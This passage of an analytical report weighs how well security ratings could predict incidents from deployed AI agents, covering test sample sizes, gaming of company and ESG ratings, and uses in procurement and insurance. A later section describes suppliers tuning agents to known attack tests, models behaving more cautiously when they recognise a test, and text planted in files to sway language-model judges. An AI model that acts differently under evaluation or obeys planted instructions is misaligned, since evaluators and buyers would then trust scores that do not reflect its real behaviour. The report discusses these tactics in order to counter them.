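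The survey can't show which explanation is correct, because RSA asked about confidence and incidents at the same time. Among organisations that need more than a week to cut off a compromised agent's access, 70 per cent reported an agent incident, against 22 per cent of those that can do it in under an hour. If detection explained everything, the faster organisations would presumably report more incidents. However, they may report fewer because they run fewer agents.

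The incident rate was 65 per cent at organisations with more than 10,000 agents and 19 per cent at those with fewer than 100. A rating based only on the number of agents would therefore have a relative risk of about 3.4 between those two groups.

The larger company looks safer when risk is measured per agent. If every agent in a company had the same independent chance of causing an incident, a company with 50 agents would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one incident if that chance were about 0.4 per cent. A company with 10,000 agents would have a 65 per cent chance if it were about 0.01 per cent. The larger company would be more likely to have an incident, even though each of its agents would be about 40 times less likely to cause one. A rater therefore has to decide in advance whether the score is supposed to predict risk per company or per agent.

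RSA's question had no time limit, so none of these percentages is a yearly base rate. RSA also didn't define "AI agent" or "security incident", and RSA's Greg Nelson accepts that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot.

Other surveys show how much the wording matters. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* covers a survey by FusionAuth, which sells log-in software, in which 65 per cent reported a confirmed AI identity-related incident in the past 12 months, well above RSA's figure for all time. FusionAuth also found more incidents among the organisations that felt best prepared. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same percentage for a much broader category of events. In a survey by Keeper Security, according to CIO Influence, more than 40 per cent had experienced an incident involving accounts or keys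 that belong to software, while 32 per cent weren't sure whether they had. Companies that don't know whether they had an incident are of little use for testing a rating.

### How many incidents a test needs

Imagine two equal groups of *n* deployments, one graded low and one graded high, with *a* and *b* incidents. The relative risk R is *a* ÷ *b*. Statisticians work with its logarithm, ln R, because chance errors in a ratio are lopsided and the logarithm makes them roughly symmetrical. The variance of the estimate is

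variance of ln R ≈ 1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n

When incidents are rare, *n* is far larger than *a* and *b*, so the 1/n terms hardly matter and the variance is close to 1/a + 1/b. The test's precision then depends on the number of incidents, and adding thousands of deployments without incidents barely improves it.

If the true relative risk is R and there are D incidents in total, about D × R ÷ (1 + R) of them should fall in the low-graded group and D ÷ (1 + R) in the other. Putting these into 1/a + 1/b gives

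variance of ln R ≈ (1 + R)² ÷ (D × R)

A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is the square root of the variance, and zero is the logarithm of a relative risk of 1.) To have an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result, called 80 per cent power, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out. So ln R must equal 2.80 standard errors, and rearranging gives

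D ≈ 2.80² × (1 + R)² ÷ (R × (ln R)²)

For a threefold risk, this is 7.84 × 16 ÷ (3 × 1.207), or about 35 incidents. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker ratings and adds the number of deployments that would produce that many incidents in a year.

| True relative risk | Incidents needed | Deployments, if 2% have an incident | Deployments, if 0.2% do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 35 | 1,750 | 17,500 |
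| 2 | 75 | 3,750 | 37,500 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.2 | 950 | 47,500 | 475,000 |

A large insurer or a supplier with thousands of customers could collect enough data for the top row. The bottom row may be more realistic for a scan of company networks, since a modest link between visible and hidden habits would produce a relative risk of only about 1.2.

Kumar and colleagues' registry has 81 records in which a generative agent acted and someone suffered harm. The incidents come from around the world and span more than four years, and nobody knows how many similar agents ran without trouble. That many incidents would be plenty to detect a threefold difference in risk if they had all happened within one group of deployments scored beforehand.

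These numbers are also minimums. With 35 incidents, a test that found exactly a threefold risk would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 6.4, which is too wide for setting prices. If companies in both groups notice only half their incidents, the test needs twice as many deployments. Incidents at different companies may also share a cause, since Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on just three model providers. If 30 of the 35 incidents came from one fault at one supplier, the test would contain only six separate causes.

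### A test that could fail

Suppose an insurer has 4,000 clients that run agents and wants to know whether a rating is worth paying for. The rater scores all of them by 31 December and gives the scores to someone who has no stake in the result. After that, nobody can change a score, a weight or the cut-off for a low grade. The rater should also submit the main comparison with the scores, because a rater who can choose afterwards among ten components and five kinds of incident will find something that appears to predict incidents.

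The insurer also has to write down what counts as an incident. One possible definition is an agent's unauthorized payment, disclosure or deletion that cost at least €500 or exposed a customer's data. Attacks on a client by someone else's agent need a separate count, and so do near misses. Alarms from monitoring software don't qualify on their own. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

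All 4,000 clients stay in the test until the end, including those that switch off their agents or change insurer. Waiting for clients to report incidents would bring back the detection problem, so the insurer should send them all the same questions every quarter. Investigators who don't know the grades should also search the logs of a random sample of clients from each grade. If they find that low-graded clients overlooked 70 per cent of their incidents and high-graded ones 10 per cent, the insurer can correct the comparison. This works only if clients have kept logs, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. The insurer should wait several months after the year ends before making the final count, given how late OpenAI found its own cases.

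The insurer then has to test whether the rating improves on a simple baseline. It would predict incidents from company size and number of agents alone, add the rating, and measure how much the forecast for new companies improves. Company size may not be enough as a baseline by itself. In RSA's survey, 26 per cent of organisations with both an identity-related and an agent incident reported losses above $10 million, against 8 per cent of those with only an identity-related incident. Adjusting for company size left the gap unchanged, while adjusting for the number of agents narrowed it to about 21 per cent against 9. If the rating adds as little as Bitsight's ratings added to industry and headcount in Hu and colleagues' study, even several hundred incidents might be too few to detect the improvement.

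Checking calibration takes even more data, because there must be enough incidents within each grade. If 500 deployments are graded C and five of them have an incident, the observed rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. The insurer should publish the predicted and observed rates for every grade, with those ranges.

### Scores that expire

An agent can change a lot within a year. The OpenAI agent that made an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment in June 2026 used a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by mid-October the company's flagship was GPT-6 Astra. If a shop's supplier changed models between those dates, the shop's June score was out of date by October. The shop can also change its agent in an afternoon by raising the refund limit from €100 to €1,000 or connecting the agent to the customer database, and neither change would be visible on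 the website.

Suppose deployments with a low grade have three times the risk of the others until something important changes, after which both groups have the same average risk. If half of the year's running time comes after such a change, the relative risk over the whole year drops from 3 to about 1.7, and the test needs about 130 incidents instead of 35.

Shorter tests would keep the scores more current. The rater could score every deployment each quarter and compare each score with the incidents of the following three months. Each quarter would have fewer incidents, though, and results from the same shop in different quarters wouldn't be independent. Better still, the rater could list the model version, tools and permissions that each score covers, and let the score expire when any of them changes. The shop or its supplier would have to report those changes.

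The base rate may also be changing. Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent in two years. They warn that the data are noisy and mix lawsuits, banned accounts and news reports, most of them about consumer products. If agents followed even half that trend, a grade that corresponded to a 2 per cent risk one year could correspond to a very different risk the next.

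## How ratings could be gamed

A rating that predicts incidents in a trial can stop doing so once contracts depend on it, because the companies it grades then have a reason to try to raise their scores. Some will do so by gaming the rating, which means raising a score without lowering the risk it is meant to measure. For example, a company might get a neglected server removed from its profile but go on using it. A rating firm that inflates the scores of companies that pay it also distorts the rating, but those companies may have done nothing wrong. The shoe shop isn't gaming its rating if it spends ten minutes adding a log-in to an open refund tool, because that change makes it safer.

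Some changes are hard to classify as gaming or real improvement. An expired certificate, for example, lowers a company's score mostly because it is a sign of wider carelessness. Software that automatically renews certificates prevents this fault without making the company more careful. A company that buys it hasn't cheated, but its score rises by more than its risk falls. If most companies buy it, certificates no longer help raters distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

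### Company ratings: anecdotes and rulebooks

Nobody appears to have measured how often companies game their security ratings. The evidence consists of anecdotes, opinions and the rating firms' own rules, which show only how a company could do it.

In an anonymous comment under an article on the security news site Krebs on Security (2018), a member of a company's security team complained of spending "a stupid amount of time" on SecurityScorecard's findings so that the company would look good to others, while internal problems that the scan couldn't find remained. This is misdirected effort more than cheating, and we can't tell from one anonymous comment how common it is.

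SecurityScorecard's weights give companies a reason to choose repairs by the points they earn, because the weights are based on correlations with breaches and not on the technical danger of each flaw. SecurityScorecard's *All CVSS v3 Issue types have a Low Severity* explains that, after studying more than 15,000 breaches, the firm put a family of software flaws in its low-severity group, including flaws rated critical on CVSS, the standard technical scale. Its *Why does a Medium Severity CVSS finding have a lower score impact* adds that a medium-severity flaw can lower a company's score less than a low-severity one.

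A manager who prioritises repairs by how many points each fix adds to the score may leave some critical flaws until last. This could be sensible if the correlations behind the score reflect what attackers exploit. But those correlations come from past behaviour and may weaken once companies choose repairs to raise their scores.

#### Disowning and excluding assets

Companies can easily ask a rater to remove an asset. SecurityScorecard's *Fast, Easy, Collaborative Refute Process* (2023) tells them to select the address or domain, click "Remove" and fill in a form. Many requests are probably justified, since Forrester says wrongly attributed assets are one of the two complaints it hears most often. USTelecom's *Enhancing Cybersecurity Scoring Methodologies* objects that scores hold internet providers responsible for machines that the providers' security teams don't control. FICO and the U.S.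 Chamber of Commerce excluded internet providers from a benchmark of industries after the providers complained.

Bitsight's *Investigating and Appealing Diligence Findings* requires a company that denies owning a server to provide evidence, such as registration records or a terminated contract. Bitsight compares this evidence with public records and its own data over seven to ten working days. The check should catch a false denial, but it may miss a company that has moved the server into a contractor's name and still relies on it.

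Companies can also exclude guest Wi-Fi networks and honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract attackers, from their ratings. Both exclusions are reasonable, because a company can't control its visitors' laptops and a decoy is supposed to look vulnerable. A senior manager signs a statement, and the exclusion lasts a year and can be renewed. Bitsight's *Guest Network and Honeypot Exclusion Overview* sets three tests for guest networks: no open ports detected for three months, no sign of hosted domains for three weeks, and blocks of at most 256 addresses. It lists no comparable tests for honeypots, even though their findings disappear from the platform. Findings on guest networks stay visible but don't affect the rating.

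Bitsight is stricter when it can't determine what some traffic is for. Its *Testing related Networks* (2019) says that all the rated company's addresses then stay in the rating.

A company can also publish a rating of only part of its network and mark it as "primary". Bitsight's *Primary Ratings* describes this as a way to highlight the part that "better reflects" the company's security, and Bitsight gives primary ratings greater weight in its search results. The rating of the whole network remains available, and customers can ask what the company left out, though a buyer in a hurry might not ask.

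#### Blocking the scanner

Blocking a scanner rarely removes bad findings immediately. Bitsight's *Finding Rescan* says that an old finding usually counts until it expires if Bitsight can't reach the machine. The exceptions are faults in encryption settings and web applications, which Bitsight closes within three days of a rescan request if the asset is offline. A company could still gain by blocking the scanner and waiting for old findings to expire, since the scanner wouldn't find new faults on the machine in the meantime.

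SecurityScorecard makes selective blocking harder by constantly changing its scanners' addresses and keeping them secret. It counts a firewall that keeps outside traffic away from sensitive machines as good security, which is usually correct. When a rater can find too few of a company's assets, a warning helps. Bitsight's *Rating Designations* includes a "Low Confidence" badge for such companies.

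#### Lowering a competitor's score

A company might also try to look better by making a competitor look worse. Gunter Ollmann, then a security executive at Microsoft, calls gaming "trivial" in *Cyber Scorecarding Services* (CircleID, 2018) and suggests that a rival could post fake lists of leaked passwords, but gives no example of anyone doing so. A SecurityScorecard article carried by SecuritySenses describes how a rival could also misuse self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. SecurityScorecard found in 2020 that such certificates had caused it to attribute shared addresses to the wrong companies, but the article presents deliberate abuse only as a possibility.

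*Tranco* (2018) examines four lists of popular websites that security researchers use to choose their samples, and finds that outsiders could manipulate all four, usually at a large scale and without significant resources. A few forged requests were enough to raise the rank of a site already listed. These lists measure popularity, however, and a security rating could be much harder or easier to manipulate.

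### How what-if questions reveal a scoring rule

Companies want to know which repair would raise their score most, and some rating services help them find out. For example, a presentation published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) lists a "score planner" among the tools for rated companies. This information is useful to an honest company, but it also reveals how the score works.

Suppose a score starts at 100 and loses a fixed number of points for each of 40 possible faults:

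score = 100 − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀)

Here x is 1 if the company has the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the hidden penalty for that fault. The company asks for its current score, then asks what the score would be if only x₁ changed. The size of the difference is w₁. With 41 answers, one for the current score and one for each fault, the company knows all 40 penalties and can look for the points that are easiest to gain, whether or not gaining them makes the company safer. If the penalties depend on one another, the company needs more answers, but it could train a model on those answers to approximate the scoring rule.

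Hanad and colleagues propose that raters answer such questions with an approximate model instead of the real rule. They took 375,408 mail security records from one commercial platform and removed duplicates, which left 5,188 distinct configurations. Each had a score from 0 to 100 and the results of up to 40 checks. For organisations that weren't in its training data, the model's predicted scores were off by 0.78 points on average. When the researchers withheld information about which checks applied, the average error rose to 1.46 points.

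Predicting the effect of a repair was much harder. Hanad and colleagues tested 51 configurations for which adopting the email record DMARC was a plausible step. The average predicted gain was 9.7 points, and the average error was 8.2. For SPF, another email record, they had only eight suitable configurations. The average error there was 15 points, larger than the average predicted gain of 10.1. In one DMARC case, the model predicted a loss of about 2 points, but the reference gain was 25.

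A second model flags predictions that are likely to be unstable. It accepted 77 per cent of the DMARC cases, with an average error of 6.9 points among those. It therefore helps somewhat to screen out the worst advice, but a company choosing between repairs worth 5 and 10 points still couldn't rely on the predictions it accepted.

The researchers warn that exact answers can leak the scoring rule, but they don't test how many answers an outsider would need or whether the approximate model prevents the leak. They trained on the platform's own records, so an outsider wouldn't achieve the same 0.78-point error. A more accurate approximate model would be more useful to an honest company, but a company trying to game its rating could also learn more from it.

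#### How much of the rule to publish

Hiding the whole scoring rule would make gaming harder, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. A company can't easily contest a penalty without knowing what caused it, and outside researchers can't check whether the weights make sense. Under the U.S. Chamber of Commerce principles, raters should disclose enough about their methods and data for customers and rated organisations to understand how a rating was produced. Raters also have a commercial reason to keep the rule secret, since a competitor could copy it.

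Bitsight already publishes its weights and SecurityScorecard its basic formula, so they can hardly keep their methods entirely secret. It would be better for them to publish what counts and why, but withhold whatever would help a company prepare for a particular check, such as the scanner's address, the date or the next set of test questions. Companies could still work to raise their scores, but that does little harm where scores closely track risk, and publishing the criteria gives outsiders a chance to find where they don't.

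### Lessons from credit and ESG ratings

Credit ratings have the longest record of these problems. The big agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s the company or government that issues a bond has usually paid for its rating, so an agency that grades strictly can lose customers. Moody's started charging issuers first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012, cited in Cornaggia and Cornaggia's 2024 paper *ESG Ratings Management*) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it started charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared.

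Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies what rating they would give and hiring the most generous. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three raters make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score is about 8.5 points too high on average.

US regulation increased the demand for high credit ratings. Rules for banks, money market funds and others relied on ratings, so a high rating was valuable to an issuer even if it was inaccurate. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, though investors could still use ratings. The agencies had to devise other standards of creditworthiness, which also need checking.

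Company security ratings have some protection against companies shopping for a better score, because the raters score companies without being asked and a supplier can't stop a customer from looking up a bad score. But the raters also earn money from companies they rate. AWS Marketplace lists a one-year licence for *Bitsight for Security Performance Management*, a tool that companies use to manage their own security, at $138,550. The listing isn't evidence that anyone has bought a better score. Under the industry principles, as reproduced by JD Supra, commercial agreements must not have a "direct impact" on a rating. That leaves room for indirect effects, for instance if paying customers get more help with correcting their records.

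Ratings of agents would lose some of this protection if they relied on inside evidence, because the supplier would choose which raters got access. The supplier could also choose among differing scores if raters of agents disagreed as much as the raters of companies did in Keskin and colleagues' comparison.

#### Scores that rose within a month

The best measurement of companies managing their scores comes from ESG ratings, which grade companies' environmental, social and governance records. Cornaggia and Cornaggia studied monthly data for 2009 to 2019 from Sustainalytics, a leading ESG rater. Sustainalytics calculated its overall rating as a weighted sum of scores on dozens of criteria, and sent each company a draft for comment before publication.

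When Sustainalytics raised the weight of a criterion by one percentage point, companies' scores on it rose in the same month by about 14 per cent of a typical change. The analysis allowed for each company's usual score on the criterion, its overall performance that month and any general trend in the criterion. The effect was strongest for preparedness criteria, many of which a company can meet by drafting a policy.

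Cornaggia and Cornaggia checked whether these gains reflected real changes. The part of the scores that followed the weights didn't predict fewer harmful incidents in the news over the next year, and there was little evidence that it predicted how companies handled toxic chemicals over the next two years. They conclude that the improvements were cosmetic and that companies had probably influenced the rater during the feedback stage. The evidence is indirect because they saw the scores but not the conversations, though they tested several other explanations and found them less convincing.

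Security ratings depend more on scans than on written policies, so companies would find it harder to do the same. But SecurityScorecard's *What is a scoring recalibration?* says the firm warns customers before it changes its scoring and shows them the projected effect on each score, which gives them time to prepare. A researcher with SecurityScorecard's data could repeat the ESG test on the firm's May 2026 recalibration. The test would check whether faults that gained weight disappeared unusually fast, and whether the companies that fixed them then had fewer incidents.

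#### Distortion by the rater

A rater's own staff can also shift scores. MIT Sloan describes research which found that committee reviews at MSCI, another ESG rater, raised companies' letter grades 20,588 times and lowered them 10,944 times. The companies may have improved, so the imbalance alone doesn't prove favouritism. In a reply to a working paper about its committee, MSCI argues that its current scores don't bunch systematically near the boundaries between grades.

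It would be useful to check security ratings for bunching just above a cutoff too. A B from SecurityScorecard starts at 80. If many buyers demand a B, an unusual number of companies at 80 or 81 and very few at 79 would be a reason to investigate. This wouldn't prove gaming, because honest companies may also stop making repairs once they reach the grade they need.

Raters can also change old scores. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite research showing that the data company Refinitiv sometimes rewrote past ESG scores, which made the scores appear linked to stock returns. A security rater that rewrote its scores after a breach could appear to have predicted it, unless someone else had a copy of the originals.

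### What gaming does to accuracy

Gaming adds a third part, G, to a score X that otherwise consists of true security T and random error E. If all three are independent, the correlation between the score and true security is

correlation of X with T = √(variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of G + variance of E))

If a score is the sum of true security, gaming and error, which are independent and have variances of 1, 0 and 1, its correlation with true security is √(1 ÷ 2), or 0.71. If the variance of gaming rises to 2, that correlation falls to √(1 ÷ 4), or 0.5. If true security has a correlation of 0.3 with later incidents, and gaming and error are unrelated to them, the score's correlation with incidents drops from about 0.21 to 0.15.

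Gaming changes how a rating ranks companies only if some companies gain more from it than others. If every company gains ten points, their order stays the same, and a rating based on percentiles wouldn't change. But a buyer that requires a score of 80 would accept some companies it used to reject, and an insurer that had worked out the risk at each score before the gaming would set its prices too low.

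Gaming may also depend on how secure a company is. In the next table, the variance of gaming is still 2, but gaming can correlate with true security.

| Who games most | Correlation of gaming with security | Correlation of score with security |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less secure companies | −0.5 | 0.18 |
| No pattern | 0 | 0.50 |
| More secure companies | 0.5 | 0.73 |

If insecure companies game their ratings most, because they have the most to hide, the score becomes nearly useless. If secure companies do it most, perhaps because they have larger security teams with time to file disputes, the score is slightly more accurate than it would be without gaming. Nobody knows which pattern is more common among rated companies, so a rater can't assume that gaming only adds a little noise.

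### How suppliers could game agent ratings

#### Showing the tester a safer agent

An agent's supplier could give the tester a version with a careful model, tight permissions and an employee who approves every refund, then sell customers a version with weaker safeguards. Volkswagen did the equivalent with its diesel cars, which ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A supplier could also game AIRQ less blatantly, by shipping strict default settings and advising every customer to relax them on the first day.

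The best check is for the rater to buy the product as an ordinary customer and test it without warning. The rater wouldn't need many tests to detect a large difference between the certified agent and the version on sale. Suppose the certified agent obeys 1 per cent of hostile messages and the version on sale obeys 10 per cent. If the rater sends 100 independent messages and flags the supplier when at least five succeed, it would catch the substitution about 98 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an honest supplier about three times in 1,000.

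Testing the shoe shop's own agent is harder. A test message that succeeded could issue a real refund, so the rater would need the shop's agreement beforehand, even if it didn't tell the shop the date. The shop might then tighten its settings for the whole test period, though its customers would also be safer during that time.

#### Tuning to known tests

A supplier that knows the test questions can train its agent to handle them. This is gaming only if the agent gets no better at handling other attacks. For example, a supplier could make an agent refuse the attacks in AgentCanary but leave it vulnerable to the same attacks in different wording.

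A rater can roughly estimate how much familiarity with the old tasks has raised an agent's score by writing new tasks of the same type. If the agent passes 98 per cent of the old tasks and 85 per cent of equally difficult new ones, the estimate is 13 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the tasks every three months would keep suppliers from learning the whole set. But someone has to write and check the new tasks, and scores from different periods are comparable only if some tasks stay the same, which gives suppliers time to learn those.

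Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave more cautiously than they would in ordinary use.

#### Moving agents out of view

The shoe shop could move its refund tool from an open server to a private connection. This would improve security if strangers could previously use the tool. But the scan would no longer detect the tool, so a rater that counts only visible faults might give the shop full marks even if its agent can refund any order to any card.

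A rater could limit the problem by treating an agent it can't see as unrated instead of safe, much as Bitsight does with its "Low Confidence" badge. Finding hidden agents requires evidence from inside the shop, such as a list of its agents that an auditor checks against the shop's payment records and bills from AI companies.

#### Text planted for automated judges

Some agent ratings use language models as judges to read a supplier's files and award marks. The supplier writes those files, so it could plant text meant to sway the judges, either by giving them instructions or by describing safeguards that don't exist. Naik and colleagues check their judges' quotations, which stops a judge from inventing evidence, but a false statement planted by the supplier would pass this check.

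AgentStripes limits the effect of planted text because its higher levels require actual runs. But runs take more time and money than reading files, so a rater that wanted to grade thousands of agents cheaply would be tempted to skip them.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The table sets the main tactics beside a possible response. Several of these responses make the rating slower or less generous to honest companies.

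| Tactic | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning a server that is still in use | Ask for ownership records and recheck removed assets at random | Longer waits for companies with a genuine complaint |
| Highlighting the best part of a network | Show the full rating beside it | Guests' laptops and decoys may still make the company look worse |
| Blocking scanners | Change their addresses and label scores that rest on few assets | Well-protected companies may get the label too |
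| Learning the rule through what-if questions | Limit the number of questions and give answers in bands | Vaguer advice about repairs |
| Faking evidence against a competitor | Confirm findings from a second source before they count | Real problems affect the score later |
| Publishing only the best of several ratings | Require a public record of every rating a supplier commissions | Suppliers may commission fewer tests |
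| Giving the tester a safer agent | Buy the product anonymously and test it without warning | Purchases, legal permission and possible real losses |
| Tuning to known tests | Replace tasks regularly and keep new ones secret | New tasks to write, and scores that are harder to compare |
| Hiding agents | Compare a list of agents with payment records and bills | The company has to cooperate |
| Planting text for automated judges | Test the agent in actual runs | Fewer agents rated for the same money |

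To keep operators from chasing easy points, a rater could change the scoring to require a minimum result in every important category, so that well-managed certificates can't make up for dangerous permissions. Naik and colleagues cite an earlier checklist for machine-learning systems, the ML Test Score, which uses the lowest of four section scores as the final score for this reason. However, one mistaken finding can then determine the whole grade.

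The rater can also recalculate its weights from recent incidents. If companies have learned to fix a fault without becoming safer, the fault's link with incidents should weaken, and its weight should fall. The scores of companies that changed nothing will then change too, and those companies may reasonably complain. Liu and colleagues' test with falsified labels didn't cover companies gaming the rating in this way.

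A rater of AI agents would need years to collect enough incidents to recalculate its weights, because resetting dozens of weights takes far more incidents than comparing two groups of deployments. A supplier could adapt to the new weights within weeks. Until it had enough incidents, the rater would have to rely mainly on surprise checks and fresh tests, which a passive scan of the internet cannot provide.

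## What procurement, insurance and oversight each need from a rating

How accurate a rating has to be depends on what its user does about a bad score.

### A $5,000 review and a $100,000 replacement

Suppose 8.3 per cent of the suppliers that a rating flags will have an incident within a year, as in the earlier example based on Liu and colleagues' classifier, and that each incident costs the buyer $500,000. The expected loss from one flagged supplier is then 8.3 per cent of $500,000, or $41,500.

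The buyer could pay $5,000 for a security review that halves the risk, avoiding $20,750 of expected loss and gaining $15,750 on average. The buyer could instead drop the supplier and spend $100,000 finding a new one and connecting its systems. Even if the new supplier never had an incident, the buyer would avoid only $41,500 of expected loss and would be $58,500 worse off on average.

An action pays for itself when the chance of an incident is higher than

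cost of the action ÷ (cost of an incident × share of the risk removed)

For the review, this is 5,000 ÷ (500,000 × 0.5), or 2 per cent. For dropping the supplier, it is 100,000 ÷ 500,000, or 20 per cent. The next table applies the same costs to the classifiers discussed earlier, at a base rate of 1 per cent.

| Suppliers the buyer acts on | Chance of an incident | Average gain from a review | Average gain from dropping the supplier |
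|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of them, with no score | 1.0% | −$2,500 | −$95,000 |
| Flagged, study of 785 organisations | 2.8% | $2,000 | −$86,000 |
| Flagged, Liu and colleagues (90% and 10%) | 8.3% | $15,750 | −$58,500 |
| Flagged, Liu and colleagues (88% and 4%) | 18.2% | $40,500 | −$9,000 |

None of these classifiers is accurate enough to justify dropping a supplier just because it was flagged. But reviewing only the flagged suppliers makes money even with the weakest classifier, whereas reviewing every supplier would lose money. A crude score can therefore be worth buying if acting on it costs the buyer little.

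Whether the review saves more than it costs depends on the assumptions. At a risk of 8.3 per cent, it still does if it removes only an eighth of that risk, but not if an incident costs less than about $120,000. The classifiers were also tested on company networks, not agent deployments. If agent incidents of this size affected only 0.2 per cent of suppliers a year, about 1.8 per cent of the suppliers flagged by a classifier with the same 90 and 10 per cent rates would have one, and the review would cost slightly more than it saved.

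### What a buyer can ask for beyond a score

Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017) reports that large corporations were already using company ratings to vet the firms they worked with. The arithmetic above supports treating new and existing suppliers differently. Turning away one of five similar bidders might raise the buyer's price by $2,000. If the next bidder has a 1 per cent risk instead of 8.3 per cent, the buyer avoids $36,500 of expected loss. For an existing supplier whose software is already connected to the buyer's systems, the same score justifies only a review.

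A contract can make that review possible. When the shoe shop buys its refund agent, for example, it could get the right to question the supplier and see test results if the supplier's score falls below an agreed level. A right to cancel immediately would be riskier for both sides, because someone else's server might have caused the drop in score.

The contract should also cover what a scan can't find. Trout and colleagues list the controls and records that an insurer should ask about, and a buyer could turn several of them into obligations:

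- The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, the tools or the permissions, and can return to the previous version.
- It shares the results of regular tests, both of ordinary work (how often does the agent refund the wrong amount?) and of attacks (how often can a hostile message trick it into paying?).
- It keeps logs of the agent's actions and hands them over after an incident.
- It reports near misses as well as losses.
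- It names the person responsible for the agent, who has the authority to switch it off.

Trout and colleagues also mention the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from strangers, open private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The shop's refund agent does all three. Nearly all the agents that Adversa AI rated do too, so a buyer that insisted on the rule would have almost no agents to choose from. The buyer could instead require a safeguard for any agent that does all three, such as an employee's approval for each refund above €50.

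Business customers also routinely refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. A general certificate of insurance is no longer enough for an agent, because the policy behind it may now exclude AI. The buyer has to ask whether the policy covers a payment the agent makes by mistake.

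A shop with 60 employees can't negotiate most of this with a large software company. It will get the supplier's standard terms, and may have to rely on a certificate, or on an insurer or larger customer that has already asked for the same things.

### How an insurer would use the number

Insurers need the least accuracy for triage, when they decide which applications to accept quickly and which to examine. The scores only have to put applicants in roughly the right order, and an underwriter can correct mistakes. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers increasingly combine automated outside scans, which take minutes, with data from cloud providers. This has made it profitable to sell more small policies, while large clients with complicated risks still get a manual assessment.

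For agents, Trout and colleagues suggest getting similar data from model suppliers. They could report which model version a client uses, whether its content filter is on, and how often the agent calls tools that move money. This is inside evidence because the client would have to agree, but collecting it could cost almost as little as a scan. It would also reveal much more about the shoe shop's agent than the shop's website does.

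Pricing requires probabilities. Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula, which in simplified wording is:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an average incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry, and the risk that many customers file claims at once.

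Suppose the shoe shop's agent has 40,000 conversations a year, and incidents happen once in 100,000 conversations and cost €5,000 on average. The expected annual loss is €2,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the payment code limits refunds, by 1 for retail and by 1.25 for shared risk, which leaves it at €2,000. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, the premium is €2,500. If a badly calibrated score doubled the estimated probability, the premium would be €5,000.

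Insurers can also write conditions into a policy. These work better when they concern something the shop controls, such as keeping the refund limit on. Making cover depend on an external score would be a mistake, because one wrongly attributed server could leave the shop uninsured. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits with time to fix problems in between. Clients that still haven't fixed them would pay more or lose their cover at renewal. Discounts can also encourage better controls. Trout and colleagues cite reductions of up to 25 per cent from cyber insurers for excellent security, and differences of up to about 40 per cent in nuclear insurance based on engineers' safety reports.

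Trout and colleagues cite the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups as evidence that careful selection and monitoring reduce losses. The gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. Better underwriting may explain part of that, but the groups were sorted into quartiles by loss ratio, so luck alone would produce some gap, and a bad year would probably widen it.

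#### Fair to the portfolio, unfair to the applicant

In the earlier estimate from Gallagher Re's claims study, roughly 3.6 per cent of the worst-scoring fifth of companies made a claim. If 100 such companies applied for insurance, 20 might have neglected both their websites and their internal controls, with a true risk of 14 per cent. The other 80 might have untidy websites but good internal controls, with a risk of 1 per cent. The average across all 100 would still be 3.6 per cent.

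An insurer that charges all 100 companies for a 3.6 per cent risk collects the right total because its errors about individual companies cancel out. A weak predictor can therefore help across a portfolio, which is why Gallagher Re could estimate that dropping the worst fifth would cut the loss ratio by about 16 per cent. But 80 of the 100 companies pay 3.6 times what their own risk justifies.

The price is unfair to the 80 because the insurer hasn't looked at the better evidence inside their companies. Most of the 100 will never claim, but that alone doesn't make the price unfair, since people whose houses don't burn down also pay for fire insurance.

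Ignoring that evidence can also hurt the insurer. If a rival inspects the 80 safer companies and offers them a lower price, they will leave. The insurer is left with 20 companies that have a 14 per cent risk but pay premiums based on a 3.6 per cent risk. Trout and colleagues expect this problem, called adverse selection, to be a serious danger with agents, because two agents that look alike to an underwriter can have very different safeguards. An insurer that uses scores for pricing should therefore let low-scoring applicants submit inside evidence, and make the process cheap enough for small companies.

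#### When 800 customers depend on one model

An insurer can have an accurate score for every customer and still go bankrupt if their claims are correlated. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 2 per cent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it should expect about 20 a year, and it will get more than 35 in fewer than one year in 1,000.

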